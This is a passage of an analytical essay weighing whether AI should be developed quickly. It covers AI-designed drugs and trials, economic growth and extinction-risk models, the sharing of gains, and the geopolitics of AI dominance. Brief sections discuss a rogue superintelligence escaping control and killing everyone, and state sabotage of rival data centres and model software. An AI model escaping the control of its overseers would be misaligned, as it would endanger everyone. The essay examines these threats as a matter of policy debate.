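The historical evidence suggests but does not show that a lack of intelligence held biology back. Amodei himself says that scientists often delayed promising work by failing to support it, and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. She already had the idea but needed money and colleagues who believed her. Millions of AI biologists would need fewer grants for salaries, but they would still compete for laboratories and trial patients.

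Amodei discusses clinical trials more fully than any other limit. He blames bureaucracy for only part of their slowness and thinks much of the rest comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a huge trial can detect such a small effect. Drugs that clearly work get through faster. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough. If AI designed much stronger drugs, he would expect each to be delayed by about a year.

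COVID vaccines were unusually easy to test, however, because so many people were catching the disease that a trial could quickly show whether a vaccine worked. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait for some participants to develop the disease. Treatments for ageing are even harder to test because ageing takes decades. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers that would show early whether a treatment was slowing ageing. Such a marker would be a surrogate endpoint, like tumour shrinkage in an early drug approval, and could mislead in the same way.

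His predictions include a fall of at least 95% in both cancer cases and cancer deaths, the prevention of Alzheimer's, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says he used no rigorous method to make them, and some go beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in a century, short of the 95% he predicts. Life expectancy doubled in the twentieth century mostly because fewer children died, as he acknowledges, so the doubling is weak evidence that anyone can slow ageing.

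Amodei also argues that new medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them. Hepatitis C is a counterexample. In the notes to the podcast debate *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) cites figures showing that modern drugs cure 95% of the patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment. Better drug discovery would do little for those people.

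### What AI has done for medicine so far

Drugs designed with the help of AI have reached the last phase of human testing. A drug normally goes through three phases of trials. The first mainly checks safety in a few people, the second looks for early signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.

Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has completed all three phases of clinical trials. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-Designed Pill Bests BMS' Sotyktu in Head-to-Head Psoriasis Trial* describes it as "designed with AI". It blocks TYK2, a protein that drug companies were already targeting, so AI contributed a better molecule, not a new idea about the disease. *Takeda to seek approval of plaque psoriasis pill* (Beaney, 2025) reports that the drug met every goal of two phase 3 trials. Both trials compared zasocitinib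 with a placebo and with an existing drug. Patients were assigned to treatments at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew who got which.

After 16 weeks on Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin, according to Takeda (2026), and about 30% had completely clear skin, according to BioSpace. In June 2026 the pill also beat Sotyktu, a rival that blocks the same protein. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for a faster "priority" review, based on phase 3 data from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Approval would help many people with a miserable disease, but it would hardly change the daily number of deaths because psoriasis seldom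 kills.

Rentosertib is closer to what Amodei has in mind, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the target and the drug. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) used one AI system to pick out a protein called TNIK from data on diseased tissue and another to generate a molecule that blocks it.

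The company tested the drug in a phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 22 sites in China. For 12 weeks the patients took a placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all groups. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on the placebo. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025.

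The gain may be large enough to matter to patients. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* (2026) gives about 80 mL as the smallest clinically important change. But the trial was very small. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) notes that the trial split its patients equally among four groups, which left about 18 in each. The placebo group's 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the difference. The researchers called their quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive" and asked for longer trials with more varied patients from around the world.

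A longer trial has begun, though only in China. McTiernan (2026) reports in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* that the trial will follow 320 patients at 47 centres for 52 weeks, and its main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient's dose on 9 September.

AI has so far removed little of the wait for new drugs, as rentosertib's timetable shows. Insilico says it now finds a drug candidate ready for preclinical testing in 12 to 18 months, compared with the usual two and a half to four years, which would save one to three years. But rentosertib entered phase 2 in August 2023, according to BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row*, and more than three years passed before the first patient in phase 3 took it. Even if every patient joined at once, the new trial could not finish before the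 autumn of 2027. Nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, went from its phase 3 result to US approval in about a year. At that pace, rentosertib would reach patients outside trials in late 2028 at the earliest.

Faster computers will not shorten 52 weeks of observation. AI could save more time by predicting which drugs will fail, since most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, and each failure takes up years of work. It is too early to tell from rentosertib whether AI is good at this. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, wrote in *AI Meets IPF* (2025) that faster discovery does not matter unless the drugs prove safe and effective in trials, and that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet passed through clinical testing. Zasocitinib's phase 3 results came out later that year.

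Some of AI's clearest benefits don't involve new drugs. Demsas cites the MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening, in which narrow AI detection software contributed to a 12% fall in interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. This probably matters for survival, because nearly everyone whose breast cancer has not spread lives at least five more years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to other parts of the body.

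None of this tests Amodei's prediction directly. The drugs now in phase 3 come from systems that are at least three years old, and those systems did only part of a biologist's job. Rentosertib therefore doesn't show that today's frontier models, let alone superintelligence, could do no better. But any drug they design will have to go through the same trials, unless regulators change the rules or AI finds a trustworthy substitute for testing on people.

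### Whether the sick should want AI to hurry

Emma Pierson is an AI professor whom Amodei mentored when she was a student. She hopes that more powerful AI will arrive late, even though she has good reason to want a quick cure for cancer. She carries a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer to one in four by the age of 40, and her mother, who also carries it, developed the disease at 45. Surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries when she was 35, a few weeks before The Atlantic published her essay *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in June 2026.

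First, she doubts that it would cure cancer soon enough to help her. AI does best where it can generate endless data, experiment freely and see exactly what happens, as in chess and, to a large extent, mathematics and coding. Data on cancer are limited and come from laboratory experiments and clinical trials, which cannot run at the speed of a computer. Experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. She adds that researchers have yet to make full use of existing AI, including AlphaFold, which has not so far revolutionised drug development.

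Amodei would reply that AI biologists could design better experiments and run many in parallel. That answers the complaint about data better than the one about time. Pierson and Amodei agree that biology has a speed limit, but they disagree about how many useful results AI could get within it. In a survey that Pierson advised, most of the AI experts expect slower progress than the heads of the AI companies do.

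Piper has similar doubts about present systems. In a debate with Demsas in San Francisco, she argued that language models are good at tasks whose results someone can check, and that curing cancer involves many tasks whose results are hard to check. This is consistent with her 2023 essay with Cotra, which was about AI that could do everything human scientists do. Demsas was cautiously optimistic, because AI is good at finding patterns and much of diagnosis and treatment depends on them. She also noted that people promise different things when they talk of curing cancer. Hassabis means tools such as AlphaFold that speed up drug discovery. Amodei, in her reading, means AI that keeps building better AI until it can solve everything, and only this version gives a reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

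Pierson's second reason does not depend on her being right about cancer. She would welcome more powerful AI if it produced only a cure, but she thinks its other effects are arriving faster than anyone can manage them. Her example is Anthropic's release of its model Fable 5. The company feared that people would use it to develop biological weapons, so it blocked most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic took it offline. The episode suggests that haste can also slow medical progress, because developers may have to withhold helpful biology along with dangerous biology until they can separate the two.

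Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, call "now or never" a false dichotomy in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They hope that humanity will eventually build superintelligence and enjoy its benefits, but only after taking the time to do it properly. They say more people would die because of a delay if superintelligence built in haste were safe, but that it would kill those same people along with everyone else. For those who are dying now, they recommend faster ordinary research into gene therapy and cancer vaccines, narrow AI to help with it, and brain preservation, in the hope that future medicine could revive the patient. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure.

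This reply depends largely on their belief that hasty superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If the chance were 5%, a dying person might reasonably prefer hasty superintelligence to the alternatives. They partly concede this when they set aside readers who do not expect a rogue superintelligence to kill them. Their point about the false dichotomy holds at any level of risk, but only for humanity as a whole. A 90-year-old, unlike a 30-year-old, would probably die during a ten-year wait for a safer system. Ordinary research and narrow AI, which they offer as alternatives, may also come too late for her. They also offer brain preservation, but nobody has ever revived a person from a preserved brain.

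*The costs of caution* is more open about this loss. It is a first-person essay by someone whose grandparents are in their nineties. Faster AI might be their best hope of living more than a few years longer. The essay still recommends going slowly, because a catastrophe would be irreversible.

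## Abundance and economic growth

Advocates of speed also expect AI to make people much richer, or at least to make most things cheap, and they usually call this abundance. An economy can be abundant in one sense of the word and poor in another, so it helps to separate three meanings:

- High total output: the economy produces far more per person than it does today.
- Low prices for necessities: food, housing, energy and medical care cost a small fraction of what they cost now.
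- Secure access for everyone: each person can get these necessities, and can count on getting them in future, with or without a job.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 people that produces $10 million a year, ten people own all the capital (the machines, buildings and software) and receive $4.6 million in total. The other 90 earn wages of $60,000 each. AI then raises output tenfold, to $100 million, and takes over most of the work. Ten workers keep jobs that now pay $200,000 each, the owners receive $9.8 million each, and the other 80 people have no income.

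Average income in this economy has risen from $100,000 to $1 million, so total output is high, but median income has fallen from $60,000 to zero. Prices may have fallen too, say from $30,000 to $3,000 for a year's necessities. Once their savings run out, the 80 people without income still cannot pay $3,000, so most people in the economy are destitute despite its high output and low prices.

The economy could easily afford to help the 80 people who lost their wages. Buying necessities for all of them would take about 0.25% of output, and replacing their old wages would take 4.8%. If the owners paid for this voluntarily, everyone would have access to necessities, but that access would not be secure because the owners could stop paying. Altman's 2021 proposal for a yearly dividend was about access, which a forecast of economic growth doesn't cover because it concerns only total output.

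### Labour that can be copied

An economy grows by adding workers, adding machines or finding better ideas. Each new worker takes about 20 years to raise and educate. Companies can build machines faster, but another machine is of little use if nobody is free to operate it. AI that could do a person's whole job would remove this limit, because a company could add workers by running more copies on more chips. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines a model that runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Some of the copies' earnings would pay for more chips, and therefore more copies. Some copies would do research, including research into better AI, which would make the rest more productive.

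Amodei considers sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year plausible once AI meaningfully accelerates science, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. At 10% a year, output grows tenfold in 24 years, and at 20% in 13. At 2%, roughly the growth rate of US income per person over the past 150 years, tenfold growth takes 116 years.

Growth that fast requires AI to take over nearly every kind of work, because whatever it cannot do holds back the rest. Suppose design and paperwork make up half the cost of a house and AI does both for free. The house then costs half as much, and a smarter AI cannot make it cheaper until machines can also lay the bricks.

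### What economists expect

One well-known low estimate is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. If AI cut costs by 20% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, for example, productivity would rise by about 1%. Using the evidence then available, Acemoglu found that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. GDP would rise by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Acemoglu's method is reasonable for estimating small changes, but the result depends on what AI could do at the time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* similarly criticises low estimates in general for considering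 recent models such as GPT-4 but not future ones.

Other forecasts from that period were higher. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists two from 2023. Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected it to add 2.8.

A large survey suggests that doubts about AI's capabilities are not the main reason economists expect less growth than AI companies do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, about half a point above standard medium-term projections. The survey then asked respondents to assume that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and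 do them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Even then, the economists expected growth of only 3.5%. They knew that actual use might lag far behind what AI could do, and in explaining their main forecasts they cited slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies.

So faster AI progress than the economists expected would not by itself persuade them of Amodei's forecast. Their forecast of 3.5% growth does seem low for a world in which machines can do most jobs at the same cost as humans. It would make sense if companies and regulators took decades to put those machines to work, as has happened with other technologies, but those technologies could not help with their own adoption.

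*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's own research institute, uses a model to show what growth in Amodei's range would require. It describes three versions of the US economy in 2030, without estimating how likely each is. Growth reaches 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of the work that office workers and professionals did in 2025, more than doubles productivity on that work, and does 90% of it without a person. Almost none of the extra growth comes from faster discovery, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely underestimate, since the model leaves out robotics and some of the ways AI research speeds itself up. Growth could also be lower than the model predicts. Fortune's *Anthropic's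 new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model counts what the economy can produce, but not whether people who have lost their wages can buy it.

US data for 2026 do not yet show which scenario is closest. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures are erratic, and the rise over the whole year was 2.4%. The average since late 2019 is 2.3%, barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI.

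The employment figures are also hard to interpret. Hours worked rose by only 0.2% in the year to the third quarter, while output rose by 2.6%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, cited by Karger and colleagues, found in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in relative terms in the jobs most exposed to AI. In August 2026 they put the relative decline at 19%. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but it was no larger at companies that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. In the Anthropic model, the three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so the data for 2026 would look much the same in any of them.

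### How much extinction risk would riches justify?

Even if very fast growth arrived and everyone shared in it, it might not be worth a serious chance of extinction. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the Anthropic model, examined this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). His answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Jones starts from what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. Typical estimates imply a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. (The exact ratio is 6.25.)

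Let *c* be a person's consumption, with today's average as 1, and let utility measure how good a year of life is, with death as 0. Two possible formulas are:

*u* = 7 − 1/*c*

*u* = 6 + ln *c*

Both formulas give a utility of 6 today and assign the same value to a small rise in consumption, so they fit the benchmark. They differ for large gains. In the first, each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before, so utility never exceeds 7. In the second, every doubling adds about 0.7, without limit.

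In a one-off gamble, AI either raises everyone's consumption permanently or kills everyone, while consumption without AI stays where it is. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times the utility after success, *u*, exceeds 6. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6/*u*.

| Consumption after success | Highest acceptable risk if *u* = 7 − 1/*c* | Highest acceptable risk if *u* = 6 + ln *c* |
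|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 8% | 10% |
| Ten times | 13% | 28% |
| A thousand times | 14% | 54% |
| Unlimited | 14% | approaches 100% |

The choice of formula hardly matters if consumption doubles, but it matters more than anything else in the calculation for the enormous gains that AI might bring. Under the first formula, consuming ten times as much already provides most of the benefit that wealth can provide.

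Jones worked through fuller versions in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should stop when the yearly risk times the value of a year of life exceeds the yearly growth. Under the second formula, it should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. Under the first, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should not start under either formula. Jones made up the 1% and 2% to show how the model behaves.

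In the other model, society faces a single risk when it adopts the AI. Consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI, and AI can lengthen life as well as raise incomes. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. Jones uses γ (gamma) for how fast extra consumption loses value. Setting γ = 1 gives the formula with ln *c*, and γ = 2 gives the one with a ceiling of 7.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
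|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, unlimited consumption justifies a 7% risk, half the risk it justifies in the one-off gamble. The figure is lower because ordinary growth would make people much richer anyway, so AI would add less.

Nobody knows the right value of γ, and people may well differ. Jones finds values of 1 or below unappealing, since they would make any risk short of certain extinction acceptable in exchange for unlimited consumption. Much of the economic literature uses values above 1. If those values are right, growth alone cannot justify a risk of more than a few per cent in this model.

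### Why longer life changes the answer

Halving the death rate, which in Jones's model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk far more than unlimited wealth does. When γ is 2, the future without AI is worth 325 units of utility, after discounting later years. More consumption can't raise that above 350, because utility cannot exceed 7 in any year. Halving the death rate raises this limit to 467, because people live to enjoy more years. Extra consumption adds very little to the life of someone who is already rich, but a healthy year at age 110 may be about as good as one at 50. Jones says that gains in life expectancy are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both are measured in years of life.

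Caring more about the future strengthens this effect. When Jones lowered the discount rate, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption fell from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. When the death rate was also halved, lowering the discount rate raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure depends partly on a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when people live longer. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones finds that the highest acceptable risk for doubling the length of life is 50%.

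These figures overstate the case for hurrying because they compare having AI with never having it, rather than with having it later. In the one-off gamble with the ceiling of 7, each person loses 0.9 units of utility for every year without tenfold consumption, about as much as eight weeks of life provide today. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work is still lowering the risk, but working out how long to wait requires a model in which the date can be chosen. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

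Faster growth does not necessarily favour taking risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much consumption a planner who cared about everyone would give up to avoid extinction. For some very small risks, the planner would give up at least 10% a year, and more if AI made the economy grow faster, because there would be more to lose.

### Whether rich countries need more growth

Post-growth economists go further than Jones and reject GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. *The economic alignment problem* applies their ideas to AI. It argues that extra income does little for people's wellbeing once they have met their needs, and that economic activity depends heavily on energy and materials. Greater efficiency would not solve the environmental problem, because companies respond to lower costs by producing more (the rebound effect). The paper therefore proposes replacing growth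 with the goal of enough for everyone within environmental limits. It also cites the economist John Maynard Keynes's worry in 1930 that an end to scarcity would deprive people of their traditional purpose.

The post-growth view is less eccentric than it may sound, because Jones's formula with a ceiling makes a similar assumption about income. Under both, someone who is already comfortable has little reason to gamble on becoming ten times richer. The paper is less persuasive in claiming that developing AGI in a growth-oriented economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. A company that wants to grow may train its model to write code or answer customers, and the model need not adopt the company's goal of growth.

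Neither argument is much comfort to the poor. Under the formula with the ceiling, someone who lives on $10,000 a year, a quarter of average US consumption, should accept a risk of up to 55% for a tenfold rise in consumption. The calculation is crude, and its benchmark comes from much richer people, but surely poorer people do have reason to accept more risk. Abundance is most valuable to those who have least, provided they get some of it, and Jones also observes that people on low incomes would be more willing to gamble.

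### Who would get the output

Critics of the abundance argument doubt that the gains would be widely shared. If income comes from owning AI systems and the chips they run on, people who own neither could gain nothing from growth. Amodei shares this worry, warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) describes sharing the gains as a harder problem than stimulating growth.

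The scenarios in the Anthropic model give an idea of the size of the problem. Changes are relative to an economy without AI.

| US economy in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total income from work | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
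| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger, but workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have otherwise. Nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. Still, most people do not lose their wages, and electricians and carers do very well because AI cannot replace them but makes the rest of the economy more productive. The economy of 100 people described earlier would require machines to take over physical work too.

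Workers would get more of the gains if companies could add chips and data centres quickly, because owners would then compete with one another and earn lower returns. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how quickly companies could add them, and the average wage in 2030 ranged from 9% below to 30% above what it would be without AI.

Workers' share of US income was falling long before AI could have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that workers received 66.2% of nonfarm business income in late 1960, and mostly between 54 and 57% since 2010. In the third quarter of 2026 the share was 52.7%, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6%*, uses a broader measure and reports that 2026 may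 become the first year on record in which less than half of US income went to workers. The long decline shows that an economy can grow for decades while workers' share shrinks, but it is not evidence against AI.

### Whether taxes or shared ownership could spread the gains

Those who favour speed could reply that a much richer country can afford to compensate everyone who loses out. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep office and professional workers as well off as they would have been without AI. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% ahead. Amodei suggests wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If job losses prove large and permanent, he would add either universal capital accounts or a basic income funded by taxes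 on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

Korinek and colleagues also describe a case in which compensation is more expensive. In it, AI replaces many workers without making the work much more productive, and companies are slow to add capital. GDP rises by 7%, but compensating the workers who lose out would use up 84% of the gain.

Growth does not automatically lead to these payments. Korinek and colleagues note that American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports mostly received no compensation. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72% of economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI, but only 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee, while the public supported all three. Retraining might turn an accountant into an electrician in the extreme scenario, but it would not help the 80 people in the imaginary economy, who have no jobs to train for.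 If they owned 5% of that economy's capital, it would earn them slightly more than their old wages. Ownership would also be more secure than a benefit that the next government could cut, although a government can confiscate shares too.

Faster AI progress could make it easier or harder to support the workers it hurts. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model* (2026) notes that very fast growth could bring in a lot of tax revenue to support them. But in the extreme scenario total income from work hardly changes, so taxes on wages would raise almost nothing extra and the money would have to come from taxes on capital. Karger and colleagues cite research showing that existing tax systems tax labour while allowing companies to deduct what they spend on automation. Changing this would take legislation, and Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act. He thinks policy can help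 most by slowing job losses and supporting those affected while society works out how people should live.

Redistribution through national taxes also leaves out most of the world. A basic income paid for by taxing American AI companies would presumably go to Americans. Someone living on $10,000 a year in a country with no large AI companies would share the risk of extinction, but would have no vote on how the United States spent the money.

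## Peace

Peace can mean that nobody is fighting, or that people live under just arrangements they freely accept. Johan Galtung, the Norwegian sociologist who helped to found peace research, called the absence of violence *negative peace*. In "Violence, Peace, and Peace Research" (1969), he used *positive peace* for a society that is also free of structural violence, meaning avoidable harm caused by the way the society is organised. In his example, a death from tuberculosis could not have been prevented in the eighteenth century, but today it counts as structural violence because the medicine exists. By that standard, new cures discovered by AI would also make positive peace more demanding, because people who could not get them would suffer structural violence.

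Peace in Galtung's definition requires justice, so it would not be enough for people to accept a settlement. Amodei expects AI to make propaganda much more effective, and a government could use AI-made propaganda to make people content with an unjust settlement.

Suppose that one government builds superintelligence and can use it to stop any attack or uprising before it starts. Nobody would die in war again, so negative peace would be complete. The government might be kind, but its subjects could not refuse its rule or remove a cruel successor, and the absence of protest would not show that they accepted it. The absence of war would not protect them from a cruel ruler either. China was not at war when the famine caused by the Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of its people. Someone who wants AI only to end war should be satisfied with this world, but anyone who finds it frightening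 also wants positive peace and has to explain how AI would bring it.

Current wars are also a weaker reason to speed up AI than disease is. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted about 160,000 deaths from organised violence in 2024, roughly as many as die worldwide from all causes in a day. The count omits deaths from wartime hunger and disease, but even several times that number would be far fewer than the deaths that better medicine might prevent. The case for speeding up AI to bring peace therefore depends mostly on the chance of a much larger war.

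### Peace through predominance

The best-known plan for securing peace with AI is in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei does not expect AI to favour peace by itself, because it can help both sides of a conflict. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, deny its rivals chips and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same bargain than to "fight a superior foe". Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

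The plan depends on four premises:

1. A lead in AI gives the coalition military superiority.
2. The lead lasts, or the coalition can use it to gain an advantage that does.
3. Rivals accept the offer instead of trying to stop the coalition first.
4. The coalition keeps its promises and remains democratic.

The historical evidence for these premises is mixed. Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, yet in those years communists backed by Moscow seized power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and tested its own bomb. After 1991 the great powers did not fight one another, which counts in favour of predominance, but terrible wars broke out in Yugoslavia and Congo, and the American lead shrank as China grew.

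Superintelligence might give its owners a larger and more durable lead than the atomic bomb did. But a larger lead would also bring the coalition closer to being a government that nobody can resist, and a just peace would depend more on the coalition's restraint. Amodei acknowledges that the plan would need "extraordinarily wise decisions".

He compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The precedent is awkward because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The coalition could share medicines and other products of AI more safely than AI itself, but the countries receiving them would remain dependent on its goodwill.

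In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and against US security interests, whatever one's views on geopolitics, mainly because nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Even the side that built it first would lose control of it. If he is right, a coalition that raced ahead before solving alignment would not gain predominance or peace.

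### Why rivals might strike first

Rivals who expect the coalition to overtake them may not wait for its offer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that destabilising advances in AI could make war between great powers more likely. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear kind. Under MAIM, any state that aggressively pursues AI dominance faces the threat of preventive sabotage, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. The methods range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy facilities, according to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

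The political scientist James Fearon explained in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why a state that expects to become weaker might start a war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year. Each would have an even chance of winning a war, which would settle the dispute permanently and cost each side the equivalent of 10 a year. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 a year to each, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

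Now suppose that one state will have superintelligence in a year and would then be certain to win a war. From then on it could keep the whole prize, because its rival would only lose 10 a year by fighting. Over ten years, the rival can expect 400 from fighting now but at most 100 from keeping the peace, even if the leader gave up the whole prize for the remaining year. The leader could promise it 50 a year for ever, but nothing would force the leader to keep that promise once it had superintelligence. Amodei's carrot has the same weakness. To be credible, the offer would have to include something the coalition could not easily take back, such as shared control of the AI.

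Defenders of predominance can reply that nuclear weapons make preventive war too destructive to be worth fighting. If each side lost 60 a year in a war instead of 10, the rival would do better to submit than to fight. The record mostly supports this reply. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, while Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, in 1981. But a state stands to lose much less from sabotage than from war, so one that would never launch missiles at a rival's data centre might well try to corrupt the software inside it.

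Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the right measures could make the threat of sabotage a source of stability. But a training run is much harder to see than a missile launch. A government might strike too early because of a false alarm, or too late because the breakthrough came from a better algorithm rather than a bigger data centre. Destroying a data centre also does little good if copies of the model exist elsewhere. If the deterrence did work, it would keep the peace by discouraging every state from rushing to dominate, so it doesn't support the coalition's plan to scale up quickly.

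### AI in the 2026 war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives some evidence of how AI affects the use of force. American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports. Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic's model Claude partly powered the American version of Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

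O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to a Reuters report cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Planners had prepared long target lists in advance, so officers did not have to judge each target in 90 seconds. But three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets might not have been rechecked.

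On the first day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school was once part of an Iranian naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015, and Google Earth showed an outdoor play area by 2017. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* concludes that guided weapons struck the building directly. Accurate weapons do not protect civilians if the military has mistaken a school for a base.

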